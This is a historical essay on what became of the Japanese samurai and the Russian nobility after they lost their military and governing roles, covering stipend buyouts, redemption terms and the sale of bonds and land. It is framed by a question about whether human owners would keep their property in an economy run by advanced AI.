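# What happened to wealthy classes that lost their military and economic function

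## What it means for a wealthy class to lose its function

Samurai in Japan, nobles in France and Russia, landlords in China and princes in India all drew incomes that originated in services they provided, usually fighting or governing. Native American nations held land under treaties that the United States had signed partly to avoid war with them. In each case a later government no longer needed the service or feared the threat, but the claims to income or land remained. Some governments bought out the claims, some abolished or seized them, and some promised to honour them but later stopped. Britain's landowners kept most of their land for a long time while the economy outgrew them.

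These histories bear on a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. If AI does all the work and people live on what they own, does history show that owners who contribute nothing keep their property? Two essayists who write about AI disagree about what will happen. Beren expects humanity to dwindle in importance, as the landed aristocracy did when industry grew up around it. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects property law to keep protecting people even once they are "pure rentiers". The historical cases can help test both expectations, but "kept their property" can mean several things, so the terms need defining first.

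### Functions and claims

A class's function is the service, such as fighting, governing or organising production, that gives other people a reason to let the class keep its income. A threat can also give people a reason to respect a claim. For example, a government may respect its boundary with a nation that can raid its frontier, even if that nation provides nothing the government wants. A rentier lives on income from property or a guaranteed payment, not from work. A displaced elite is a wealthy class that has lost its function but keeps its claims to income. Not every rentier belongs to a displaced elite. A landowner who lives on rents and also commands the county's soldiers still has a function.

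A wealthy class's function is what its members do, and their property can stay just as productive after they stop doing it. A field grows the same rice after its landlord has moved to the city. This puts a displaced elite in an awkward position, because its property is still worth taking and whoever takes it loses no service by doing so. Economists might count saving, choosing investments and bearing risk as services that owners provide. Owners who choose investments do help to organise production, and to that extent they have a function. In the AGI scenario, though, AI would choose the investments too, leaving owners only the small service of bearing losses and refraining from spending their capital.

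The kind of claim the class holds also matters. Some claims are to a physical asset, such as a field, a mill or a house. To take one, somebody has to occupy it or get a court to change the title, and somebody then has to run it. Other claims are to payments that a state owes, such as a stipend, a pension or a government bond. The state can end these without soldiers or a new manager, because the treasury can stop paying or pay in money that has lost its value. A third kind is a right guaranteed by a treaty or constitution, such as a former ruler's allowance or a nation's exclusive use of a territory. Although these rights look strongest on paper, the party that guaranteed them often has the power to amend the guarantee, and the holder may have no court whose rulings that party must obey.

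Some claims are mixed. Peasants, not the state, paid a French lord his feudal dues, but he could collect them only while the courts treated them as property. A company share is also mixed. The company owns factories and machines, but the shareholder holds a set of rights under company law.

Claims end in four main ways. In a commutation, the state replaces a continuing payment or right with a one-time settlement in cash or bonds. In a confiscation, it takes property without paying, although it sometimes pays an indemnity years later. In a repudiation, it refuses to keep a promise that it or its predecessor made. In dilution, a group's share of total wealth falls because other people's wealth grows faster. This requires no decision, and the group may still be getting richer. The categories can overlap. If a government turns stipends into bonds and then lets inflation destroy the bonds' value,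 the commutation becomes close to a confiscation.

Whether a commutation was generous depends on the price, which historians often quote in years' purchase, meaning the price of an income stream as a multiple of one year's income. Take a lord with a permanent income of 100 a year. At 20 years' purchase the state pays him 2,000. If he can lend that out at 5 percent, he has 100 a year again and has lost nothing. At 6 years' purchase he gets 600, which brings in 30 a year, so 70 percent of his income is gone. The fraction he keeps is the multiple times the interest rate:

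20 × 0.05 = 1, but 6 × 0.05 = 0.3.

A multiple alone is therefore not very informative. Ten years' purchase is half price when money earns 5 percent and full price when it earns 10. The form of payment also matters, since 20 years' purchase in bonds that sell at 60 percent of face value is really 12. A lord's willingness to sell does not show that the price was fair either. If he thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that the state will stop paying for good, an income of 100 a year is worth only about 950 to him at 5 percent interest. He should then accept an offer of 1,000, even though the same income would fetch twice that if it were safe.

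### Smith, Tocqueville and Schumpeter

Adam Smith gave one of the earliest accounts of a class losing its function in Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he argued that the lords gave it away themselves. Smith began with a country that has no foreign trade and no fine manufactures. A great landowner there collects far more food than his household can eat and has nothing to exchange it for, so he uses it to support retainers, who eat at his table, and tenants, who hold land at his pleasure for much less than it yields. Both groups depend on him for their living and must obey him, which is how the medieval baron became a judge in peace and a commander in war. The king could not take over these roles, because enforcing even a small debt on a baron's land would, Smith thought, have taken almost as much effort as putting down a civil war. Smith's recent example was Cameron of Lochiel,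 a Highland gentleman whose rents never exceeded £500 a year but who took 800 of his own people into the rebellion of 1745.

Then merchants arrive with things to buy. In Smith's mocking example, the lord buys a pair of diamond buckles with money that would have fed a thousand men for a year. His spending still supports many workers, perhaps more than before, but each craftsman has hundreds of other customers and owes him no obedience. The lord dismisses his retainers, merges farms and sheds tenants. When he asks the remaining tenants for higher rents, they demand long leases in return, which make them independent too. He ends up "as insignificant as any substantial burgher or tradesman in a city", a result that neither the lords nor the merchants foresaw.

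Smith's lords lose power while their rents go up. Afterwards they live under the same courts as everyone else, and nobody in Smith's story takes their land. If they are ruined, it is by their own spending. Smith thought riches seldom stay long in one family in commercial countries, because a man who can spend everything on himself often sets no limit to his spending. The story is perhaps too neat. Smith supported it with anecdotes, some of which he half doubted, such as the claim that the Earl of Warwick fed 30,000 people a day. Lochiel is also an odd example, since he lost his hold over his men because the king's army defeated the rebellion, rather than because he spent his money on luxuries.

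The French politician and historian Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856, better known in English as *The Old Regime and the Revolution*), worried much more about what happens to the income. He started by asking why the Revolution, which set out to destroy what was left of feudalism, broke out where feudalism was least burdensome. In much of Germany in the 1780s, a peasant still could not leave the estate or marry without his master's permission, and in some states he owed three days' labour a week. In France, serfdom had almost vanished so long ago that people had forgotten when. French peasants bought and sold land freely, and a great many owned some.

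The French lord had also stopped governing the peasants. Officials appointed by the king's provincial administrator or elected by the villagers assessed the taxes, repaired the church and ran the parish meeting. The administrators told their deputies that the lord was merely the parish's principal inhabitant. He often kept a court, but the crown had cut its powers so far that he valued it mainly for the fees. He also kept his dues. Peasants paid him when land changed hands, ground their corn at his mill, pressed their grapes in his press, and owed him perpetual rents they had no right to buy out. "The political element had disappeared; the pecuniary element alone remained," Tocqueville wrote, and in some instances this income had grown.

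Tocqueville gave two reasons why French peasants hated feudal dues. First, a peasant who owns his plot feels every charge on it, whereas a tenant would deduct the charge from his rent. Second, people put up with a lord's privileges, much as they put up with taxes, as long as he keeps order, gives justice and helps the weak. Once he stops, they see the same dues as a neighbour taking their money. Tocqueville pointed to England, where tithes and several feudal charges survived but few people minded them, and where the chief landowners still ran the country.

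This account is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes to live on capital, but the comparison doesn't clearly separate the effect of lords losing their function from the effect of peasants owning land. France had peasant landowners and idle lords, while England had few peasant landowners and busy lords, so either difference could explain England's calm. The Rhineland, where revolutionary feeling spread fastest in Germany, doesn't settle the question, because its peasants owned land and also lived almost as freely as the French, and it bordered France. The evidence fits the claim that people come to hate payments to a class that no longer does anything for them only slightly better than it fits the claim that people hate such payments when they feel them directly, whatever the recipient does.

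The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter turned the idea into a general theory in a 1927 essay on social classes, which appears in French in his *Impérialisme et classes sociales* (1984). In this theory, a class's rank depends on how important society considers its function and how well the class performs it. A class can therefore fall because its function loses importance, as a mounted warrior's skills did once infantry had guns, or because it gets worse at a job that still matters. Schumpeter applied this to business too. In a passage from his work on economic development, quoted by the economist Langlois, he wrote that the entrepreneur's importance must diminish, just as the military commander's already had.

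A class that loses its function may also lose its rank, but the theory is less useful for predicting when. It could take ten years or two hundred, since the wealth a class built up while others needed it can last long after they stop. The length of that delay is most of what matters to a living owner, and only the cases can give an idea of it.

### Property as a general rule

On a rival view, a wealthy class does not need a function to keep its property. Once property rights are general law, they protect owners whatever they do, because everyone else relies on the same rights. In *Socialism* (1922), Ludwig von Mises distinguished estates from economic classes. An estate was a legal status, such as lord or serf, which people normally had by birth and kept until death. An economic class is a position in the economy and needs no special legal status. Mises argued that anyone who sees what private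 ownership does for production has reason to defend it, whether or not they own property. On this view, the French lords lost their dues because the dues were privileges of an estate, so ordinary owners have little to learn from their case.

Guive gives the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and would win if it came to a war. They don't do this partly out of affection for Alaskans, but he argues that the main reason is that seizing everything would leave every other owner wondering who was next, and the economy would collapse. He allows for exceptions, many of them in military encounters between peoples who shared no legal system.

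The argument is a good one, but it depends on other owners fearing that the same could happen to them. If a government can persuade them that this class is a special case because it is feudal, foreign or treasonous, it may be able to take the class's property and frighten hardly anyone else. The argument also risks being circular. If every property that a state abolished is classed afterwards as a mere privilege, no case can count against the view. A fairer test is how the law treated the claim before it was abolished. French commoners could and did buy lordships, including the dues, which makes the dues look much more like ordinary property than the word "privilege" suggests.

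### Four outcomes

A displaced elite can do well on one measure and badly on another, so each case requires looking at four outcomes separately: absolute wealth, share of total wealth, political power, and the later standing of the families.

A class's absolute wealth is what it owns, adjusted for price changes. Its relative share is the fraction of all wealth that it owns. Suppose a class owns half of all wealth, and its wealth grows at 2 percent a year while everyone else's grows at 5. After 50 years the class is 2.7 times as rich as it was and owns 19 percent of the total. After a century it is seven times as rich and owns about 5 percent, even though nobody has taken anything from it. Beren's expectation is mainly about share and Guive's is about title, so both could be right.

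Political power covers offices, votes, command of armed men, and the ability to block a law. A class can lose this power long before it loses its money, as Smith's barons did. The loss also puts its money at risk, because the class can no longer block laws that tax or abolish its income.

The standing of the families means how their children and grandchildren do in schooling, occupation and income. Families can keep that standing after confiscation takes their land and bonds, because they can still read, know how officials think and have relatives who can help them. A class can also keep its land for centuries while the families in it go bankrupt and sell to newcomers, who take over the houses and sometimes the titles. A historian who follows the estates may then reach the opposite conclusion about the class from one who follows the surnames.

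## Japan's samurai and the exchange of stipends for bonds

In the 1870s the Japanese government bought out the stipends of its entire warrior class, mostly with bonds. On paper, the richest samurai received the smallest share of their stipends' value, and the poorest received close to full value. Within a few years, most of the poor had sold their bonds, while the greatest of the former lords were among the highest earners in the country.

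The samurai were once warriors living on their own land. During the civil wars of the late sixteenth century, regional lords moved them into towns as standing armies and taxed the villages directly. When the wars ended, the lords kept the samurai on as officials (Yamada 2021, *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*). Each lord paid his samurai families hereditary stipends, usually in rice. Some 250 to 300 lords ruled their own domains under the shogun, a military ruler with thousands of retainers of his own.

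After two centuries of peace, the samurai governed rather than fought, and there were far more of them than the work required. About 400,000 households, nearly 5 percent of the population, belonged to the class. Stipends took more than half of a domain's spending, or about 70 percent counting the lord's own income, according to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*. William Griffis, an American teacher in Japan, complained in his diary in 1871 of "an excess of officials and lazy rice-eaters who do not work". Lower-ranking samurai from two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, had overthrown the shogun's government in January 1868 and begun to rule in the emperor's name, so the men who later ended the stipends were samurai themselves.

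### Cuts before any compensation

The new government first cut the incomes of the defeated shogun's direct retainers, who numbered about 22,000. What each man kept depended on how early he had submitted. The 340 high-ranking men who submitted before July 1868 went on receiving taxes from their old fiefs until January 1870, when the government replaced this income with stipends worth 85 percent less on average. Nearly 5,800 who submitted later ended up with about 15 koku of rice a year each (a koku is about five bushels), and the owner of a 10,000-koku fief lost 97 percent. Those who followed the shogun's family to a smaller domain at Shizuoka averaged 10.9 koku, too little to support a family. About 5,000 gave up samurai status and got nothing. Nakamura estimates that the shogun's retainers as a whole lost 82 percent of their stipends in under two years.

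The other domains made their own cuts, under central orders. In 1869 the government set each lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue and told the domains to reduce their retainers' stipends to match. Many domains cut senior samurai to a tenth of their old stipends and left the lowest ranks alone. The lords' own incomes often rose, because many of their households had been living on less than a tenth of domain revenue. By 1871 total stipends had fallen by 38 percent, and retainers' stipends by 44 percent.

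### The stipends become a national debt

In August 1871 the government abolished the domains and took over their debts and stipend payments. It had gathered an army from three domains in case the lords resisted, but none did. Yamada, following the historian Hiroki Ochiai, attributes this largely to relief at being freed from the debts. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years'. The lords kept their private assets and received pensions and places in a new peerage.

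The government treated some of the domains' creditors much better than others. It repaid foreign lenders in cash, and it let domains repay 3.7 million yen that farmers had advanced because it feared the farmers would revolt. But it cancelled more than half of the domestic debt and gave the merchant moneylenders long-dated bonds for much of the rest. Those bonds sold so far below face value that, by Nakamura's estimate, about 80 percent of the debt had in effect disappeared. Several of the big Osaka lenders went bankrupt. They were still working financiers, although the domains had come to rely on them less. A government short of money could evidently hurt people who still had an economic function as well as those who had lost it, and the ability to cause trouble seems to have protected creditors better than having a function did.

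The stipends now took between a quarter and a third of government spending, Basco and Tang report in *The Samurai Bond*. Meanwhile the samurai were losing what remained of their military role. A conscription law of January 1873 ended their monopoly of the army and navy, and in March 1876 the government forbade them to carry swords.

### From a voluntary offer to a compulsory exchange

Some officials wanted to pay very little. A finance ministry plan of 1872 would have cut samurai stipends by a third and peers' stipends by about three-quarters, then replaced what was left with bonds worth six years of the reduced stipend. Yoshida Kiyonari, the vice-minister who went abroad to borrow the money, thought the samurai should get nothing. Senior ministers objected that the plan was too radical, and the government dropped it.

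In December 1873 the government offered to buy out samurai with stipends of less than 100 koku, and a year later it extended the offer to larger holders. Those who volunteered received six years' income for a hereditary stipend or four for a life stipend, roughly half in cash and half in bonds. About a third of stipend holders accepted. At a return of 8 percent, the rate Nakamura uses, six years' income would replace 48 percent of a hereditary stipend. Small holders who refused would get 11.5 to 14 years' income in 1876, so in hindsight those who accepted sold far too early. But stipends had only been cut since 1868, and many samurai needed the cash. Most of the needy spent the money on living costs and were soon in difficulty again. The government stopped the scheme in July 1875.

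Along with the offer, the government introduced a tax on stipends, with rates from 0.2 to 35 percent and an average of about 10 percent. It earmarked the proceeds for the army, so the samurai helped to pay for the conscripts who replaced them. In September 1875 it switched the stipends from rice to fixed sums of money, based on the average price of rice from 1872 to 1874, which meant that they would no longer keep up with the price of food.

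The law of August 1876 then made the exchange compulsory for everyone still drawing a stipend. Ministers argued that the relation between lord and retainer had ended in 1867, so there was no longer any reason to pay, and that the money would do more good in modernising the country. The table combines the official scale, given in full in an earlier draft of Basco and Tang's paper, with Nakamura's count of recipients. The income kept (years' purchase times interest) does not account for the stipend tax.

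| Yearly stipend | Years' purchase | Interest | Income kept | Recipients | Average bonds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25 to 38% | 519 | 60,527 yen |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 47 to 66% | 15,377 | 1,628 yen |
| Under 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 81 to 98% | 262,317 | 415 yen |
| Stipends already open to sale | 10 | 10% | 100% | 35,304 | 265 yen |

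A great lord with a stipend of 100,000 yen a year received bonds worth five times that, or 500,000 yen. At 5 percent interest, they paid 25,000 yen a year, a quarter of his old income. His loss was a little smaller after accounting for the stipend tax. If he had been paying the top rate of 35 percent, his income after tax had been 65,000 yen, and he kept 38 percent of that. He was also still very rich, since 25,000 yen was roughly what 350 labourers earned in a year.

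A samurai with a stipend of 20 yen a year received 14 times that amount, or 280 yen, in bonds. At 7 percent interest, the bonds paid 19.60 yen a year, or 98 percent of his old income. But a poor family needed 100 to 120 yen a year to live. The average holder of 7 percent bonds received 29 yen a year, or about 8 sen a day (100 sen to the yen), when a labourer earned 24 sen a day. Even the middle group, who received an average of 97 yen a year, could barely live at the level of the poor on interest alone. Only the 519 people at the top, most of them former lords, could live well on their interest.

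The fourth row is odd because its stipend holders lost no income. They could already buy and sell their stipends, and 92 percent of these stipends were in Kagoshima, the old Satsuma domain. The terms are consistent with the government feeling bound to treat a tradable claim more like ordinary property, or with it being wary of Satsuma, which had one of the strongest armies in Japan.

The exchange gave about 314,000 people bonds worth 174 million yen. Earlier voluntary payments brought the total to 210 million yen, which Basco and Tang put at nearly half of national income and six times government revenue. The revenue multiple looks too high. Stipends cost 17.6 million yen in 1876, about a third of revenue, which implies revenue of about 53 million yen and a multiple closer to four.

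How much the class kept depends on the starting date. Interest on the new bonds came to 11.5 million yen in 1877, 35 percent less than the stipends of the year before. But stipends had already fallen from 34.6 million yen in 1869 to 22.7 million in 1871. Including interest on the voluntary payments, the class ended with 14.5 million yen, which was 42 percent of its 1869 income, or about 35 percent after adjusting for price rises up to 1878. Nakamura concludes that the settlement, though formally compensated, was in fact close to uncompensated. That slightly overstates the loss for a class that kept two-fifths of its money income, though it is fair for the shogun's retainers. His figures also show that the uncompensated cuts before 1871 took about 12 million yen a year, compared with about 8 million for everything that followed.

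### The revolts and the inflation

Four major revolts broke out within a year. The last and largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, in which more than 30,000 former samurai followed Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution who had left the government in 1873. His followers had lost their domain, their swords and their place in the army, and these losses probably mattered more to them than the bonds did. They came from the one region where most holders had kept their full income, and Saigō himself had enthusiastically supported the 1872 plan to cut and buy out the stipends.

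The revolts failed partly because the samurai had always served separate domains and never coordinated. Most of them also stayed at home. In Yamada's explanation, the government had already found places for the people best able to lead a rebellion, such as lords, senior retainers and skilled administrators, and the rest could not do much without them. Farmers had rioted on a huge scale against the land tax in December 1876. The government also worried that landowners might back the rebels, and in 1877 it cut the tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value, but it did not improve the samurai's terms, even though they fought a war.

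Suppressing the Satsuma Rebellion took eight months and cost about 42 million yen, roughly seven times what the bond exchange saved the government each year. The government paid for much of it by printing money. Prices rose, the market price of the bonds fell, and a samurai who received 29 yen a year in interest could buy less and less. Many samurai sold their bonds. By 1882 and 1883, samurai held only 17.8 percent of the bonds originally issued in the areas for which Nakamura has figures. The share was under 7 percent around Osaka and 38 percent in Aichi, the highest of any area. Samurai had also mortgaged many of the bonds they still held.

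The government never defaulted. It finished redeeming the 7 percent bonds in 1891, the 6 percent bonds in 1893 and the 5 percent bonds in 1906, but it repaid most of the small bonds to people other than the samurai who had first received them. Deflation between 1881 and 1885 had made money more valuable again, so anyone who bought bonds cheaply during the earlier inflation and kept them did well.

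### Work, loans and retraining

Since the bonds could not support them, most samurai needed to find work. Some domains had tried before 1871 to turn their retainers into farmers, but farmers already owned the good land and would not sell it cheaply. The few samurai who succeeded mostly became poor peasants. The national government later offered business loans, sent settlers to the northern frontier and hired samurai daughters in its silk mills. The loans continued until 1890. In one survey of 342 state-backed ventures, 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent lost money and 35 percent had mixed results. Ventures run by former senior samurai generally did better because these men had more capital and management experience.

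Government jobs probably helped more. Former samurai initially held nearly 80 percent of public posts, and Yamada cites an estimate that the state employed about 30 percent of them. Others became teachers. Nakamura, by contrast, says that only a small part of the class found such work, but he gives no count. Even on the more optimistic estimate, only a little over half of samurai households eventually found an income from the state or from business. But the children of former samurai tended to do better at school than other children, and researchers have tried to trace this advantage through surnames.

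### Banks built on the bonds

In August 1876 the government also changed the banking law. A national bank could now deposit government bonds worth 80 percent of its capital and issue the same amount in banknotes. This gave the new bonds a use and helped support their price. The number of national banks rose from 6 in 1876 to 153 in 1879.

By 1879 samurai and peers together had supplied 76 percent of the banks' capital, but Nakamura shows that the share was this high mainly because of the great lords' money. Fewer than a tenth of ordinary samurai became shareholders, and they put only 12 percent of their bonds into the banks. Merchants and moneylenders ran many of the banks from the start and gradually took over others.

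Unlike small samurai, the lords could raise their income by depositing their bonds in the Fifteenth National Bank, which admitted only peers. They deposited 29 million yen of 5 percent bonds, and the bank lent 15 million yen of its notes to the finance ministry. It collected interest on both the bonds and the loan, and paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent on capital of 17.8 million yen. These dividends came to between 1.8 and 2.1 million yen a year, while the bonds alone would have paid under 1.5 million. A lord whose income had fallen to a quarter of its old level could use the bank to bring it back to about a third.

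Basco and Tang used the bonds to study how a sudden supply of credit affects an economy. The number of samurai in each prefecture depended on how the shoguns had distributed domains in the seventeenth century, and the exchange was compulsory, so the distribution of bonds did not depend on where growth was expected. The value of bonds per head ranged from 40 yen in Tokyo to 0.14 yen in Yamanashi. The study compares 38 prefectures between 1874 and 1940, relating growth in output per head to bonds per head in 1876, railway stations per head in 1885, and the product of the two. It also controls for population, schooling and urbanisation.

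Bonds and railways had no significant effect on total growth in any period. But in prefectures with more bonds and early railways, farming, forestry and fishing grew more slowly, services grew faster, and workers moved out of farming. Leaving out Tokyo weakens this pattern but does not remove it.

Basco and Tang write that in places with rail access, 1 percent more bonds went with nearly 12 percent more growth in services between 1874 and 1890, but this estimate is for a place with one station per thousand people. The average prefecture had about one per 400,000. In their earlier draft, the effect of bonds on services is −0.102 + 11.68 × stations per thousand people. At the average of 0.0025, this is about −0.07, so more bonds went with slightly slower growth. The effect turns positive only at more than three times the average number of stations per person, so the services result depends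 on the best-connected prefectures. The study follows the places where samurai received bonds, regardless of who held them later, so it cannot show whether the samurai gained.

The Japanese economy grew steadily even after the government had taken more than half of a ruling class's income. This counts against Guive's argument that stripping one group of its property would frighten every other owner. The likely reason is that the government was strengthening other people's property rights at the same time by issuing title deeds to farmers and landlords, who therefore had little reason to think they would be next. Nakamura (1985), in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (1)*, argues that farmers' ownership was already so strong that the lords could not turn their old rights over land into estates, whereas many French and German lords did.

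### The lords after 1884

The former lords kept their wealth much longer than their retainers did. Only 67 people had received bonds worth more than 100,000 yen, and they remained in the country's top income group, alongside the big industrialists, until the Meiji era ended in 1912. The former lords also regained some political function. A law of 1884 reorganised the peerage, partly to counter a movement for democratic rights, and from 1890 peers sat in the upper house of the new parliament. Many of them lost heavily when the Fifteenth Bank closed in the banking panic of 1927.

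The peers lost their wealth after Japan's defeat in the Second World War. In November 1946, under American occupation, the government imposed a one-time tax on household wealth above 100,000 yen, at rates from 25 to 90 percent. It collected most of the tax in 1947, while inflation was destroying the value of cash and bonds and a land reform was taking landlords' farmland. The constitution that came into force in May 1947 abolished the peerage. The tax applied to every large fortune, including those of industrialists who still ran their companies, so the peers' lack of a function does not explain why they lost their money.

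## Russia's nobility from compensated emancipation to confiscation

Within one lifetime, Russian nobles lost land first with compensation and then without it. In 1861 the tsar's government freed their serfs and compensated the nobles for the land the serfs received, mostly in government securities paying 5 percent interest. In 1917 and 1918 the Bolsheviks, the communist party led by Lenin, took the nobles' remaining land and cancelled the state's debts.

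The nobles' control over the peasants began as payment for military service. Nafziger (2013), in *Russian Serfdom, Emancipation, and Land Inequality*, describes how the tsars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries granted land to the men who fought for them. Land was plentiful and labour scarce, so a grant was worth little if the peasants could leave for a better master. A series of decrees, and finally a legal code of 1649, tied the peasants to the estates.

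Peter III ended the nobles' side of this exchange in February 1762, when he abolished compulsory service. Officers still could not resign during a campaign or in the three months before one, and soldiers below officer rank had to serve for 12 years first. The Presidential Library's *Issue of the Manifesto on Freedoms of the Nobility* reports about 7,500 resignations over the next ten years, most of them from the army. Moon argues in *Rural reforms 1762–1855* that abolishing compulsory service removed the original rationale for serfdom. Nobles still kept their serfs until 1861.

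Many peasants thought the land had never belonged to the nobles. "We are yours, but the land is ours," they told their masters. Soon after emancipation, an official asked a peasant in Riazan province how the tsar could compensate the landlords if he gave the peasants everything. The peasant answered that the tsar would pay the landlords salaries according to their service.

By 1861 nobles were no longer obliged to serve the state, but they still filled many posts in the army and the civil service. About 36 percent of male peasants belonged to private owners. In the fertile south the owner or his manager directed work in the fields, while around Moscow many owners took cash dues and let their serfs weave or trade. Owners also judged and punished their serfs, and on some large estates they ran courts and paid for a few public services that the state did not provide. Nafziger cites research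 suggesting that serfdom was still profitable when the government abolished it. Alexander II had warned that if serfdom was not abolished from above, it might start to abolish itself from below. When delegates from the provincial nobility complained that officials had shut them out of drafting the emancipation law, the police brought them a formal reprimand.

### How the redemption scheme worked

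The government called the buyout redemption. In simplified form, it had five steps:

1. The landlord and the peasant community drew up a charter, which set how much land the peasants would have and what they owed for it each year. The landlord could take back any land above a local maximum. He kept the forests and meadows, and he had a right to at least a third of his land.
2. The state divided the yearly dues by 0.06 to get a price.
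3. The state advanced 80 percent of the price, or 75 percent if the peasants took less land than the charter had given them. If the two sides had agreed on the deal, the peasants often owed the landlord extra money or labour as well. If he had forced it on them, he lost the remainder.
4. The state subtracted any mortgage debt on the estate and paid the landlord what was left in bank notes and certificates bearing 5 percent interest.
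5. The peasants paid the state 6 percent of the advance every year for 49 years. Of this, 5 percent was interest, 0.5 percent repaid the loan and 0.5 percent went into a reserve.

Take dues of 10 roubles a year for each male peasant, the most that a landlord in Moscow province could charge. The price was

10 ÷ 0.06 = 166.67 roubles,

or 16.7 years' purchase. In a forced deal the state advanced 80 percent of this, which was 133.33 roubles. At 5 percent, that paid the landlord 6.67 roubles a year, so he kept two-thirds of his old income from the dues. The peasant paid 8 roubles a year instead of 10, but over 49 years this came to 392 roubles.

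Most deals in Moscow province were forced, and by 1883 landlords and peasants had agreed on fewer than 14 percent of them. Agreement was more common in farming regions, where landlords wanted their former serfs' labour. A landlord who managed to get the whole price and invested it at 5 percent would have kept 83 percent of his income. Even the forced terms were slightly better than what Japan later gave a middling samurai, and the Russian landlord also kept the rest of his estate.

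Many landlords received much less than 133 roubles because they were already in debt. The state made redemption loans of about 860 million roubles, around a third of Russia's national income in 1861, and held back at least 320 million, or 37 percent, to pay off mortgages. In Simbirsk province it held back about 48 percent. At the national average, 49 roubles would have gone to the creditors of the landlord in the example, leaving him 84. The deduction reduced his debt by the same amount, so it did not make him poorer, but it left him less cash when he had to start paying for labour that his serfs had given him for nothing.

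The bonds also traded below face value, so anyone who needed cash quickly had to sell at a loss. At a discount of a fifth, 84 roubles in bonds would have fetched about 67. A landlord who could wait lost nothing by the discount and kept collecting interest.

### Did the peasants pay too much?

Historians have usually said that the price peasants paid for land favoured the nobles. It was based on the dues serfs had owed, which were often higher than the rent the land would have earned. A serf near Moscow, for example, might have paid his dues mostly from what he earned by weaving. The price therefore included some payment to the landlord for the serf's labour, although officially the peasant was buying only land.

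Small plots were especially expensive for their size, because the first desiatina (2.7 acres) carried half of the maximum dues. If the full allotment was three desiatinas and the maximum dues were 10 roubles, a peasant who got one desiatina owed 5 roubles instead of a proportional 3.33. Nafziger also reports research on nine districts of Moscow province, where dues per peasant fell from 9.36 to 8.44 roubles while dues per desiatina rose by 8.3 percent.

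*Did Russia's Emancipated Serfs Really Pay Too Much for Too Little Land?* (Hoch 2004) argues that the standard view that the serfs overpaid rests on bad statistics. Hoch compared the redemption price with what peasants paid for land on the open market between 1863 and 1872. By his estimate, the allotted land was worth 1,070 million roubles, even on assumptions that he thought understated its market value, and the state charged the peasants 867 million. If this is right, the nobles got about 81 percent of what their land was worth and nothing for the labour. But a peasant buying on the open market could choose his plot, while under redemption the landlord chose which land to give up and could keep the best. Hoch's prices may therefore be too high for the land the peasants received.

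How landlords fared probably differed by region. In the fertile black-earth provinces, where landlords had depended on unpaid work in their fields, the dues may have been worth only about half of the labour they replaced. A landlord near Moscow could do well under the same rules that undercompensated a landlord in the south.

Redemption also relieved landlords of having to collect from peasants who might not pay. The treasury now owed the landlords interest and collected from the peasants itself. About 80 percent of former serfs had entered the scheme by 1877, and a decree of 1881 required the rest to enter it in 1883. When the government cancelled the peasants' remaining payments in 1907, the treasury bore the loss, and the nobles continued to receive interest on any bonds they still held.

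### Ruin or a change of investments

Nobles held 73.1 million desiatinas of land in 1877 and 43.2 million in 1911, a fall of 41 percent. Historians agree that nobles sold a great deal of land but disagree about why.

In the older view, the nobles did not know how to farm without serfs, so they borrowed, fell behind on their debts and sold their land. In *Russia*, the British writer Donald Mackenzie Wallace reports a landowner's remark that his class had once kept no accounts and drunk champagne, and now kept accounts and drank kvass, a cheap drink made from bread. Wallace thought this was far from the whole story. A chapter on the nobles' political organisation in *The Politics of Rural Russia 1905–1914* partly supports the older view. Some landowners, especially in the west, took up commercial farming with hired workers, as the Prussian landlords had done, but most still relied on labour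 services from the peasants or rented them land on short leases.

In *Nobility and privilege in late imperial Russia*, Becker (1988) rejects the idea that the nobility declined. He argues that many nobles sold land because rising prices made it sensible, and that they moved into the professions and invested in securities. Whether these nobles declined depends on which of their assets one counts.

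Nobles as a group could have become richer between 1877 and 1911 even though they lost two-fifths of their land. If land prices had risen by 69 percent over that period, the land nobles still owned in 1911 would have been worth as much as everything they owned in 1877, even before counting the money from sales. Land prices did climb steeply in these decades, and grain exports more than quadrupled between the 1860s and the 1890s. But rising prices do not show that any particular seller did well. A noble who sold his estate at a good price of 100,000 roubles but owed the bank 80,000 would have kept only 20,000.

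By 1905 only about a third of noble households owned land. This fits Becker's account of a class with other ways to earn a living, but it would also fit widespread ruin. Many of the landless had never had an estate, because officials could reach noble rank by promotion. Becker is probably right that acreage is a poor measure of the class's wealth. To determine how the nobles who sold land fared, one would need to know how much money they had left after paying their debts and what they bought with it.

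The government took the older view and tried to stop the sales. In 1885 it founded the Noble Land Bank, which lent to landowning nobles on easy terms with their estates as security. A cheap loan could save a family from a forced sale, but it could also let them keep living beyond their income and end up deeper in debt. Noble landholding kept falling, and Becker's chapter on the attempts to stabilise it is titled "Exercises in Futility".

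### More power, with less land

The nobles kept a public function long after they lost their serfs. Haimson, in the introduction to *The Politics of Rural Russia 1905–1914*, writes that about 30,000 landed noble families effectively ruled the countryside because the central bureaucracy hardly reached beyond the provincial capitals. Each county's nobles elected a marshal, who was also the senior state official there and sat on every local body, including the draft board. The Russian nobles were thus still governing after they had sold their dues to the state, unlike the French lords Tocqueville described, who kept their dues after they stopped governing.

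The peasants still did not accept them. In the autumn of 1905, after Russia had lost a war with Japan, peasants rose against the estates across much of the country. Several senior officials, including Prime Minister Witte and his agriculture minister, Kutler, proposed to expropriate all the private land that peasants were renting. Landlords would have kept the land they farmed themselves, so the proposal came close to distinguishing rentiers from owners with an economic function.

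The landlords rejected the plan. In November 1905, 203 of them from 33 provinces met in Moscow, and nearly all of them declared private property inviolable. They asked the government to send cavalry and mounted police to the countryside and to punish whole villages that rebels had come from. The government dropped the plan. From November 1906 it encouraged peasants to leave the communes and farm as private owners, which the landlords had recommended as an alternative to giving up their own land.

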